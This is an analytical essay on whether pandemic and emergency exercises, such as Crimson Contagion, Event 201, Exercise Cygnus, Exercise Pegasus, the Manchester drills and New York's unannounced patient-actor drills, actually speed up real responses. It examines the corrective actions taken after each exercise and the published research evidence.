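Other strengths went unused because leaders didn't draw on them. Robert Kadlec, the head of the preparedness office, had directed Crimson Contagion and probably knew its lessons better than anyone. On 2 March 2020 he learned from a news report that he was to lead HHS's response, and the White House Coronavirus Task Force later removed him from its meetings. In August 2019, HHS had also praised the CDC for keeping the public and emergency workers informed, but an exercise couldn't show whether the White House would let the agency do this in a real pandemic. On 25 February 2020, the CDC official Nancy Messonnier warned Americans that the virus would seriously disrupt their daily lives. The White House then took control of the agency's public statements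 and allowed it no public briefings from March through June.

### Whether HHS had time to act

A draft of the after-action report is dated October 2019. Kadlec signed the cover letter on 9 December, three weeks before the CDC heard of the new virus, and the final version is dated January 2020. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that the pandemic arrived before they could act on the findings.

This defence is convincing for the largest problems. HHS could not have built a domestic mask industry between August and January, and it couldn't appropriate $10 billion for itself. The defence is weaker for the small problems. HHS suggested adopting a request form that FEMA already had. Officials could also have asked lawyers for a memo on the Defense Production Act, written down the rules for redirecting grants, and collected contact details for the state press officers they couldn't reach during the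 exercise. None of this needed Congress or a final report, since the people involved had seen the problems in August. New Mexico, one of the 12 states, did use lessons from the exercise.

The recommendations didn't encourage speed. HHS set no deadlines for them, so they fell short of being corrective actions. It worded many of them as things an agency "should consider", and it recommended developing a national strategy for allocating scarce supplies without saying who should do it.

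Many of the problems were also older than the exercise. GAO counted 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal department or agency between 2009 and 2019. It examined 19 after-action reports from exercises and real outbreaks in that period and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned several agencies, including 54 about coordinating operations and resources and 52 about managing information. GAO didn't check which ones the agencies had since fixed, so the count doesn't prove that they neglected the problems for ten years. But the government had been warned about confused roles many times before Crimson Contagion, so it had much longer than five months to act.

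A second defence, that officials had rehearsed for a different disease, is only partly convincing. The fictional virus responded to an existing drug, and the government had a partly useful vaccine in storage, whereas neither was available when COVID-19 began. That difference explains why the exercise was a poor guide to treatment, and the long practice of planning around influenza may have distracted officials from testing for an unfamiliar virus. But the lack of money, masks and authority would have hampered the response to almost any fast-spreading disease, and the players had run into those shortages even with a drug that worked.

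### Late decisions by the White House

Before anyone fell ill, the emergency fund was empty, the lead agency couldn't assign tasks, and there were too few factories. These were failures of preparation, but asking Americans to keep apart didn't require a stockpile or a new appropriation, so the White House could have done it weeks earlier.

In late January, Chinese scientists warned the deputy national security adviser that the virus was spreading out of control and that roughly half of the cases had no symptoms. They advised him, "don't think 2003, think 1918", meaning the influenza pandemic rather than the much smaller SARS outbreak. According to the committee, the warning reached Trump immediately. On 9 February, a health official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned senior colleagues that the United States was only a couple of weeks behind China. The administration concentrated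 on keeping the virus out of the country for another 36 days.

In the administration's defence, the warnings look clearer now than they did then. The United States had few confirmed cases in early February, and closing schools and businesses based on Chinese hospital figures would have been an extraordinary step. But the case count was low partly because the CDC was testing so few people and its surveillance was missing at least half of the infected arrivals. A working test might have brought the decision forward by giving the president's advisers American evidence, and a better exercise could have helped to prepare one.

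Even if HHS had carried out every recommendation from Crimson Contagion by Christmas, the White House guidance might have come out on the same date. An escalation threshold, such as a required meeting once a new virus was spreading freely in another country, might have brought the question to the president sooner, but he could still have decided to wait. Better preparation would have mattered more for supplies, because even an early decision to buy masks would have been held back by the shortage of money and factories.

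The fastest part of the response was the vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, which delivered a vaccine in record time. The committee attributes part of the programme's success to years of federal research spending before the pandemic, so some of the time saved in 2020 came from capacity the government had paid for before it knew which virus it would face.

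## Event 201 and Britain's Exercise Cygnus

HHS was responsible for acting on Crimson Contagion but had only five months before COVID-19. British ministers had more than three years after Exercise Cygnus, a government rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016. They had to act on it, but the government kept the report secret. Event 201, a public exercise held in New York in October 2019, was the closest of the three to the real pandemic. Its organisers made their advice public but had no authority to make any government follow it.

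### Event 201 and its advice

*Event 201*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise on 18 October 2019. The centre ran it with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen players watched invented news broadcasts, heard briefings from "staff" and discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and public communication. Nearly 130 guests attended, and anyone else could follow online.

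The players included executives from Marriott, Lufthansa and Johnson & Johnson, as well as George Gao, who headed China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Stephen Redd, a deputy director of its American counterpart. They were asked to recommend actions, so nobody had to order or fund them.

In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. It resembles SARS but spreads more easily, because people with mild symptoms can pass it on. Cases double every week in the first months, so a government that waits four weeks faces 16 times as many cases. No vaccine is possible in the first year. Some countries control the virus at first, but it keeps coming back, and eventually none can. After 18 months, 65 million people have died.

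When COVID-19 appeared, some people falsely claimed that Event 201 had predicted or even planned it. The centre replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had explicitly said the scenario was not a prediction, and that the inputs behind the fictional death toll were not similar to the new virus.

The three organisations made seven recommendations. They wanted governments to agree with companies in advance on how to use their logistics and distribution networks, to pay for faster development and manufacturing of vaccines, drugs and tests, and to work with airlines and shipping companies to keep travel and trade going. They wanted larger international stockpiles of medicines and more emergency finance. They also urged business leaders to lobby for preparedness, and governments and media companies to find better ways to counter misinformation.

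The organisers addressed these recommendations to governments, businesses and international bodies in general, and didn't assign them to any particular official. The closest they came to a deadline was saying that governments should aim to finalise their agreements with industry before the next large pandemic. They suggested that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog, could help monitor progress, but the board couldn't make anybody act. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) issued the recommendations on 17 January 2020, three months after the exercise, when the next large pandemic had already begun.

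Nobody appears to have traced a faster decision during COVID-19 to Event 201, though one is possible. Gao and Redd worked for agencies that had to respond within weeks, and another player, Jane Halton, chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Showing that any of them acted sooner because of the exercise would take testimony or documents from the time, and none seem to be public. Operation Warp Speed did roughly what the organisers had recommended on vaccines, but it built on much older federal research. The Nautilus magazine article *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* describes the seven recommendations as "mostly ignored".

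Following all the recommendations quickly might not have helped either. The organisers warned against unjustified border measures and wanted key travel routes kept open, with extra disease control for transport workers. The scenario assumed that no country could keep the virus out for good, and on that assumption closing a border looks mostly like economic damage. But Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 later heard that Taiwan had limited the spread of the virus by combining early travel restrictions with rapid testing and quarantine. Taiwan is an island that had been hit hard by SARS, so other countries might not have managed the same.

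### The same advice in Clade X

In *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, told the trade publication Contagion that the centre's exercises are "primarily educational tools" for showing leaders how disruptive a pandemic could be. Three months is a short time for an educational exercise to change a budget, so the centre's previous exercise, Clade X, is a fairer test. It took place in May 2018, about 20 months before COVID-19 reached the United States.

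The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* describes a full day in Washington in which ten prominent people, many of them former senior officials, played US leaders at meetings of the National Security Council. A fringe group had engineered a virus and released it in Germany and Venezuela. According to the centre's summary, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed...* (2018), 150 million people died within a year, 15 million of them in the United States. The centre then set out six goals for the country, and some of them resemble the later advice:

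| Subject | Clade X, 2018 | Event 201, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Be able to make new ones within months | Pay for faster development and surge manufacturing |
| Use of existing capacity | A national plan for using all US healthcare assets | Advance agreements on using companies' capabilities |
| International arrangements | A strong and lasting global health security system | Larger international stockpiles and more emergency finance |

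The centre's staff briefed congressional aides on the findings in July 2018 and the CDC that September. Susan Brooks, a sitting member of Congress, was one of the players, and she later took part in a second run of the scenario, which CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes. Yet the overlap suggests that the centre still considered the main gaps open in January 2020. Pearce (2019), in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, wrote that every fictional pandemic from Johns Hopkins since a smallpox scenario in 2001 had shown that nobody was nearly prepared.

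### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was a functional exercise, which British officials call a command post exercise. According to Public Health England's official report, *Annex B* (2020), more than 950 people from the UK's four governments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part over three days. They worked from their usual desks where possible and held meetings in real time. Ministers and officials attended four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

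The fictional "swan flu" could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Play began in the seventh week of the British response, almost the same point at which Crimson Contagion would begin, on day 47. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. The planners also fixed the times of the COBR meetings, so Cygnus couldn't show how soon ministers would have met on their own.

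Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It supported this with 22 detailed lessons and grouped them under four main recommendations:

- write a single overview of who does what in a pandemic;
- prepare legal changes that would suspend restrictions in an emergency;
- study how the public would react to severe measures;
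- build the capacity to move extra resources into hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead.

Several lessons concerned speed. Local responders said central government demanded more information than they could supply in the time allowed. The department that collected their reports couldn't combine them into a coherent picture, because some described the situation as under control and others as close to catastrophe. Only eight of the 42 local partnerships took part, so a real pandemic would have produced about five times as many reports. During the exercise, one regional office told the public that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". Local commanders were planning from at least three sets of figures, all derived from the same data.

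The lesson most obviously relevant to 2020 was about social care. Under the health service's draft plans, hospitals would make room by moving patients into care facilities, but local responders doubted that those facilities could cope. Nobody could say how many places the facilities had, because private companies ran much of the sector.

### Why the work stalled

Unlike the advice from Event 201, these lessons went to people who had the power to act on them. Prime Minister Theresa May and a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started work in March. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) reconstructs what happened next. Heather Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel officials to hand over documents and testify.

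According to Hallett, nobody at the February meeting mentioned the central finding that the country couldn't cope. Ministers did agree to consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board's work plan left out all three. This may have slowed the response more than any other omission in the episode, because the government had not worked out a stay-at-home policy before it ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020.

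The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the health department hadn't committed enough people to the work, and in April 2018 ministers gave themselves another year. The ministerial committee did not meet after February 2017. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, 60 days before the stay-at-home order.

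By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. This count is a rough measure because it gives a lesson about holding meetings of health ministers the same weight as one about expanding social care, and because officials may have completed some of the other eight only after COVID-19 arrived. Scotland had done better, with eight lessons incomplete when the pandemic struck. The finished work in London included a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing deaths. The bill is the most likely to have saved time, since lawyers can adapt an existing text faster than they can write a new one. The plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care were unfinished.

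Officials most often attributed the delays to Operation Yellowhammer, the UK government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the secretariat responsible for civil emergencies put nearly all its other work on hold to concentrate on it. Northern Ireland paused its work on hospital and social care capacity throughout 2019, and meetings of Scotland's pandemic board lapsed for months. Wales, however, seems to have been delayed because it was waiting for the UK government to update the 2011 national influenza strategy.

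Yellowhammer doesn't fully explain the delay. Well before January 2019, the board had missed its first deadline and the warning about staff had come. Hallett concluded that the work would have been late with or without Yellowhammer. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response, and it had larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. These benefits may well have sped up parts of the response, but they were a lucky by-product of preparing for a different emergency and didn't include a plan for care homes.

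The board's existence may even have done some harm by giving false reassurance. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that because there was a structure for the work, "I'd been reassured that essentially everything was in hand". A minister who had seen a list of the lessons not yet fully implemented might have asked harder questions.

Four government bodies had refused every request to release the Cygnus report, according to a submission to ministers published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The Guardian obtained a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government published the report on 20 October 2020, exactly four years after the exercise ended. Hallett thinks wider publication might have prompted people to respond to the findings.

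Publicising Cygnus might not have been enough, since Event 201's organisers broadcast everything and little followed. But Cygnus's findings would have reached different readers, such as councils, nurses and care-home companies, who could have started changing their own plans without a minister's permission. Mark Lloyd, then chief executive of the Local Government Association, told the Inquiry in 2023 that councils would have planned differently if they had known about issues such as quarantine. Quarantine had come up in another secret exercise, called Alice, which his association didn't hear of until 2022.

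### What planning for influenza left out

Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, and dealt with MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak. They came up with 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

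The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them but produced neither the paper on South Korea nor the quarantine plan. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' responses sooner "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier". This is the closest thing in the British record to an admission that an unfinished action caused a delay, though the department didn't say how long.

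Hallett blames a division in officials' thinking. They expected a pandemic to be influenza, which they planned to live with and treat. They expected diseases like MERS to stay small, so Public Health England used "large scale" to describe an outbreak of a few hundred cases. Nobody considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how to stop a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread. As a result, no exercise in any of the four nations before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. When COVID-19 came, the government virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy and had to build a testing system from scratch.

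Cygnus made this worse by starting late. It began in week seven of an influenza pandemic, when the virus is already widespread, so participants could not practise stopping it. South Korea and Taiwan had instead prepared on the assumption that enough testing and quarantine could halt an outbreak, and in January 2020 South Korea was quickly finding and isolating cases.

An influenza exercise could still have been useful, because the weakness in social care and the confused reporting had nothing to do with the type of virus. Officials did not fix the weakness in social care either. Even better plans would not have guaranteed early decisions. In its second report, the Inquiry concluded that the response of all four governments was often "too little, too late", as NEN's *COVID verdict* relates, and that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what those governments did and failed to do.

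### Exercise Pegasus and the new rules

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years. She wanted outside experts to challenge the planning. She said governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will take each step.

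The government responded with Exercise Pegasus, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes as the first of its kind in nearly a decade. Its main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic. Every government department, the devolved governments and local partnerships were due to take part, and there were thousands of participants.

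Pegasus therefore included the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. It may still provide little evidence about whether a faster response would have worked, because the organisers set the dates in advance. The simulated pandemic presumably reached its next phase on 9 October however quickly people acted in September. The exercise also covered only one disease, although the government expects the lessons to apply to others.

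On 25 March 2026, less than five months after live play in Pegasus ended, the government published a new pandemic strategy that draws on early findings from the exercise. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the strategy. It replaces the 2011 strategy, which Public Health England had suggested reviewing after Cygnus. The replacement came more than nine years after that exercise. According to NHS England, when Pegasus began, officials were still working on a response plan that would set out national roles and responsibilities, much like the overview that Public Health England had recommended in its Cygnus report.

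The full report on Pegasus is taking longer. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to *Disease Control*, a health minister's answer to Parliament (Dalton, 2025). Counting from that date, Hallett's three months ran out in February 2026. The government has chosen to wait for a fourth phase, on recovery, and publish one report on the whole exercise. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that this phase would take place in the summer and the report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). As of early December 2026, the report doesn't appear to be out.

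Local officials who struggled with containment in October 2025 have had to wait more than a year for the full findings. The delay can be defended because the exercise still has a phase to come and hasn't strictly concluded, but containment and recovery are separate problems. The public can at least follow the government's action on the Inquiry's recommendations through an online dashboard that accompanies the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). If the government keeps to the three-year cycle, the next national exercise will take place by autumn 2028. That exercise would be easier to judge if the Pegasus report included some times, such as how long participants took to decide on containment after the first reported cases.

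## Whether exercises shorten response: corrective action and timed drills

An exercise report saves time only if somebody acts on it before the next emergency. Britain didn't finish acting on most of the lessons from Cygnus, but we can't judge from one exercise how often findings lead to faster responses. Researchers have studied emergency exercises for decades, and some health agencies have timed their staff in unannounced drills. Their results are better evidence of what practice can do, although very few studies have measured speed in a real emergency.

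### From a finding to a faster response

After an exercise team records a problem, somebody has to take on the job of fixing it, find the money and carry out the change. The change then has to last until an emergency, even if the people who made it have left, and it has to be relevant to that emergency.

In an invented example, a health department takes three days to approve urgent purchases because only its director can sign for them. The exercise team recommends training deputies and paying them to be on call, which would cut the wait to one day. The chances below are also invented, and each applies only if the previous steps succeeded.

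| Step after recording | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody takes on the job | 0.8 | 80% |
| The department funds the change | 0.5 | 40% |
| Staff carry it out | 0.7 | 28% |
| It survives staff turnover | 0.7 | 20% |
| It matters in the next emergency | 0.6 | 12% |

The finding has only about a 12 percent chance of speeding up the next response, even though no single step looks hopeless. The change would save two days if everything worked, so the average saving is a little under six hours. If the department set the money aside in advance, the chance would double to 24 percent, while making sure somebody takes on the job would raise it only to 15 percent. Changes that cost almost nothing, such as HHS adopting a request form that FEMA already had, avoid the weakest step, which is funding.

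Under FEMA's exercise doctrine, US emergency managers are supposed to list corrective actions in an improvement plan, track each one until it is complete, and use a later exercise to check whether it worked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2009 that FEMA had developed systems for tracking corrective actions, but that the White House's Homeland Security Council and state participants weren't systematically checking whether anyone had carried them out. GAO's later review of biological exercises didn't cover corrective actions, so it provides no real probabilities to replace the invented ones in the table.

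A completed action doesn't guarantee a faster response either. The department in the example could mark the action complete on the day it appointed the deputies, even if nobody in the purchasing office knew that they could sign. To find out whether the change worked, somebody would have to submit an urgent order while the director was away and time it.

### Why the same lessons come back

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, investigated why American emergency services keep reporting the same problems. They read official reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, leaving out exercises, and spent a day questioning 11 experienced incident managers, most of them chiefs from big cities. The same five subjects came up repeatedly: command, communications, planning, resources and public information.

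Confused command is the clearest example of a problem that recurred across disasters. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a Florida committee complained that no single person had been in charge. In 1995, responders to the Oklahoma City bombing set up the incident command post in three different places within hours. The 9/11 Commission expected the command problems of 2001 to recur in any emergency on that scale. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, federal command centres had overlapping roles. A fire chief who worked in New Orleans said you couldn't walk two blocks without finding another command post, and that nobody coordinated them.

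The managers described failures at almost every step between identifying a problem and fixing it. Agencies leave embarrassing details out of their reports because they fear punishment, so other agencies can't tell what to change. By the time a report appears, politicians have turned to other issues and the money has gone elsewhere. Agencies that do write a new procedure often don't practise it enough, and under stress their staff go back to the old one. Only the people on shift that day take part in an exercise, and different people tend to attend the next one. A chief from Oklahoma City thought the department had learned from the 1995 bombing: "Then the incident hits and we have the same problems all over again."

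Emergency services can change quickly in the right conditions. Within 18 months of the Columbine school shooting in 1999, police tactical teams across the United States had changed how they respond to a gunman. Fire departments took five years to set up teams to rescue trapped firefighters, and lost many firefighters in that time, although many in the field already knew the teams were necessary. The managers gave three reasons for the speed of the police: parents everywhere were frightened, the local police admitted their mistakes, and a national network sent the new procedure to every department. An exercise can produce an honest admission and a new procedure, but it rarely frightens the public, so it is harder to get money to act on its findings.

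Donahue and Tuohy give good evidence of how fixes fail, but much weaker evidence of how often they fail. They read the reports informally, without a coding scheme, and used broad categories. Almost any large emergency has some trouble with communications, so two reports that mention it may describe different faults. *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money* cites a British summary of 24 exercises and incidents since 2005 that also found persistent problems, but a list of recurring problems can't show what share of all findings recur.

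### Confidence, knowledge and speed

Training researchers often use the Kirkpatrick model, which separates four possible results of a course or exercise: participants may like it, learn from it, behave differently at work afterwards, or improve what their organisation achieves. Only the last two could shorten a response, but most research on exercises deals with the first two.

Skryabina and colleagues' 2017 scoping review covered 86 studies of health emergency exercises, 65 of them American. Participants generally knew more about plans and procedures afterward and felt more confident in their ability. Few studies followed participants for long or looked at a real emergency, so the reviewers couldn't say whether the gains lasted or improved the response.

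The knowledge gains can be large. In *What a disaster*, a study of hospital preparedness, 9 of 50 staff passed a test before an exercise and some teaching, and 21 of 42 passed afterwards. Even if all eight who didn't return would have failed, the pass rate rose from 18 percent to 42 percent. But staff who can pass a test on a disaster plan may be no quicker at carrying it out, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the exercise rather than the teaching.

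Participants' confidence is weaker evidence that exercises shorten response. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 percent of participants in tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia thought they were better prepared. They answered at the end of the exercise, before anything had tested whether they were.

The research has improved only slowly. A 2025 review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 usable studies on how to run better exercises. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise, and only six reported enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying what components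 of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, found little systematic research on whether full-scale exercises build knowledge and skills.

It is hard to test whether exercises shorten response, because large emergencies are rare and researchers can't schedule one to follow an exercise. Money is a smaller obstacle. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, yet had little systematic data on which programmes worked.

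### Manchester's hospitals and its fire service

In Manchester, an attack did follow soon after two exercises. On 22 March 2017, 108 health commanders and other responders took part in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, hospitals and ambulance crews ran Exercise Socrates in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at the airport. Both exercises tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. On 22 May, 54 days after Socrates, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and the health service used the plan.

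Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Of the 28 who had taken part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Of the 13 who had attended Elsa, only five said the same of it, and three of those five had also been at Socrates. These numbers are too small to give more than a hint that rehearsing in real time helps more than discussion.

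According to the interviews, the exercises could have saved time in several ways. Ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round the hospitals to ask how many patients each could take, because the plan already set those numbers. Managers were confident enough to use the plan because they had seen it work in Socrates. Hospital staff had also fixed some simple problems with blood supplies in the weeks between the exercise and the attack. In terms of the invented example, a finding got through all five steps in less than two months, before many people had time to change jobs or forget.

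The survey gives less support. People who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher than those who hadn't (3.61 against 3.06), but the two groups rated their performance on the night about the same (4.06 against 3.94), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence consists of people's opinions, collected three to seven months later, and includes no measured times, although Skryabina and colleagues call it strong and objective. The comparison could also hide a real benefit. Staff who had missed the exercises worked under the same plan as colleagues who had attended, and beside them, so if the plan made everyone faster, the two groups would look alike.

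Manchester's other emergency services had rehearsed too, with a much worse result. In Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on the Trafford Centre shopping mall in May 2016, a police inspector refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, which delayed them by 90 minutes, according to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021). When the real bombing happened a year later, fire crews took two hours to arrive, and for the first 40 minutes only one paramedic was in the room where the bomb had exploded. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that the inquiry's chair, John Saunders, called the exercise "a disaster".

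The police duty officer had too much to do in the exercise and again on the night of the bombing, when other services found it hard to reach him by phone. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for this, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. On the night, the services were also unsure whether a gunman was at large, so the causes weren't identical. But the exercise had shown that police could keep firefighters waiting for a long time and that one overloaded officer could delay everyone else.

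The services made several of the fixes within nine days of the bombing, according to a Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service timeline that dates them to May 2017. The control room changed its instructions so that a fire commander automatically goes to the scene. The three emergency services started a shared radio channel, which their control rooms test three times a day. A dedicated line to the police duty officer followed in June. None of these changes looks expensive, and the services could have made them all in the year after Winchester Accord. As with Columbine, the deaths seem to have created an urgency that the exercise hadn't.

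### Timing people without warning

New York City has some of the best measurements of response time in drills. Its health department sends actors into hospitals with a convincing story and, in some cases, a painted-on rash. Almost nobody on the staff knows the patient is healthy. Observers, or the actors themselves, record how long staff take to give the patient a mask and move them to a separate room, which are both steps that protect other people in the waiting area.

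In *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017), actors posing as patients described symptoms of measles or MERS. The department then adopted targets of masking patients within one minute and isolating them within ten. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used the same targets for a bird flu scenario in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands.

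| Drills | Number | Median minutes to mask | Median minutes to isolation | Both steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles and MERS, emergency departments, 2015–16 | 95 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 78% |
| Bird flu, emergency departments, 2026 | 42 | 2 | 9.5 | 55% |
| Bird flu, all facilities, 2026 | 73 | 2 | 11 | 60% |

The medians make the hospitals look faster than they were because they leave out patients whom staff never isolated, which happened in 21 of the 73 drills in 2026. If those drills count as the slowest, the median for all 73 was between 11 and 19 minutes, probably towards the upper end. Results also varied, so a fast citywide median doesn't help an infectious patient who goes to a slow hospital. In 2015–16 the slowest recorded isolation took 57 minutes, and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least one drill.

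The drills also suggest why practice for one disease may not carry over to another. In 2015–16, staff completed both steps in 88 percent of the drills in which they asked about travel, but in only 21 percent of the others. Hospitals had learned to ask a question that suited MERS and Ebola, but the patient in the 2026 bird flu drills hadn't been abroad and had instead picked up a dying duck in Central Park. Staff asked about travel in 80 percent of these drills. At the initial screening they asked about sick or dead animals in only seven of the 73, even though organisers had given every facility's coordinator a handout on bird flu beforehand.

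### Whether repetition lowered the times

The emergency departments don't seem to be getting faster. The median time to isolation was nine minutes in New York's Ebola drills of 2014–15, 8.5 minutes a year later and 9.5 minutes in 2026. Kyaw and colleagues describe their overall times as similar to those in earlier rounds. Most of the staff had probably changed over the decade, and both the disease and the group of hospitals were different, so the drills may have led to improvements that these figures don't capture. Still, repeated drills in the region haven't brought times down to a lower level.

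*No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) comes closer to a proper test. It reports on 50 drills at 41 New York community clinics, run in three rounds between April 2015 and December 2016. The median time until staff gave the patient a mask or referred them to the medical team fell from five minutes in the first round to two in the second and third. The drop may reflect learning, but it could also be chance. Among the 13 clinic networks that took part more than once, the median change from one round to the next was zero.

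After that first step, the time to isolate the patient rose from under a minute to two minutes. Ali and Williams suggest that clinic staff may have become more careful, for example by cleaning their hands and explaining to the patient what was happening. If so, the slightly slower response was better, and a clinic that looked only at its time would have wrongly concluded that it had got worse.

The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It could reliably detect a drop of five minutes per round, but clinics started from a median of five minutes, so a drop that large was hardly possible. Where they could, organisers also chose different clinics within a network for each round, so a faster result in the third round would often have required one clinic to learn from another's drill. About 95 percent of the participants who filled in a questionnaire said that the drill had made them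 better prepared, although the timings did not show a clear improvement.

The World Health Organization has an even longer record from its Western Pacific region. Since 2008 it has held Exercise Crystal almost every year to check whether it can reach the official in each country who must report dangerous outbreaks. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025), in *Exercise Crystal*, compare 16 runs. The organisers reached 57 percent of participating countries by telephone in 2008 and 60 percent in 2024, which is little improvement over 16 years. The figure varied widely in between, rising from 29 percent in 2016 to 87 percent in 2017.

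Countries did better on other tasks. The share that reported the simulated event rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 91 percent in 2023, then fell to 57 percent in 2024, when the scenario involved an unfamiliar insect-borne virus. Attendance at video or telephone conferences rose from 38 percent in 2015 to 100 percent in 2024, though officials presumably learned more about using video calls from COVID-19 than from any exercise. Goddard and colleagues credit the progress in reporting partly to years of training, written guidance and new legal provisions. The exercise may have helped show where these were needed. It records only whether a country responded, not how quickly.

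US health departments use call-down drills to prepare for handing out medicines. After an anthrax attack, for example, a city might have to give antibiotics to its whole population within 48 hours. In a call-down drill, organisers ring or text the people who would run the dispensing sites and record how many answer, how long they take and how many could come in. The drill measures a real delay, but the result depends heavily on when the organisers call.

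A French hospital tested its staff alert system before the 2024 Paris Olympics. According to *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*, more than 80 percent of staff answered during the day, and the hospital could have assembled reinforcements within half an hour. At night, 3 percent answered, because the others had silenced their phones. The system couldn't override silent mode, and managers were still looking for a solution when the account was published. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, since participants would have assumed that their colleagues would answer. Repeating the test wouldn't help much until the hospital found another way to wake people.

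Organisers can also shorten the time between practice and correction. In *Refining mass casualty plans with simulation-based iterative learning*, a hospital team ran five small simulations, used what they learned in two larger ones, and revised the written plan as they went. When the people who find a problem also rewrite the plan, the change is less likely to be left undone. This would be harder in a national exercise, where a change may need the agreement of several ministries.

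### New Mexico's account of Crimson Contagion

New Mexico was one of the 12 states in Crimson Contagion, and its officials say the exercise helped them in 2020. They discuss how its lessons shaped the state's response in *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19* (2021), a podcast from CNA, an American research organisation. The guests were Chris Emory, who headed health emergency management at the state health department, and Cynthia Holmes, who for the first 200 days coordinated the state's joint information centre, which brings together press officers from different agencies so that they give the public the same message.

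Their account is plausible. The exercise had exposed confusion over public information and over who should ask whom for help, and a state could fix some of this without waiting for the federal government. Staff had about seven months between the exercise and the state's first cases, and many of them would still have been in the same jobs.

By the summer of 2020, New Mexico had the virus under better control than neighbouring Arizona and Texas. Dendinger (2020) quotes the lieutenant governor, Howie Morales, as saying that the state had moved quickly and that, before the first case, officials had discussed how much testing they would need. Morales contrasted this with the federal government's delays.

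But Scientific American's *How New Mexico Controlled the Spread of COVID-19* attributes that success to widespread testing and science-based targets. Players in Crimson Contagion hadn't practised finding cases. If testing was the main reason for New Mexico's success, the exercise can't explain much of it, though it may have helped the state's staff work together while they organised the tests.

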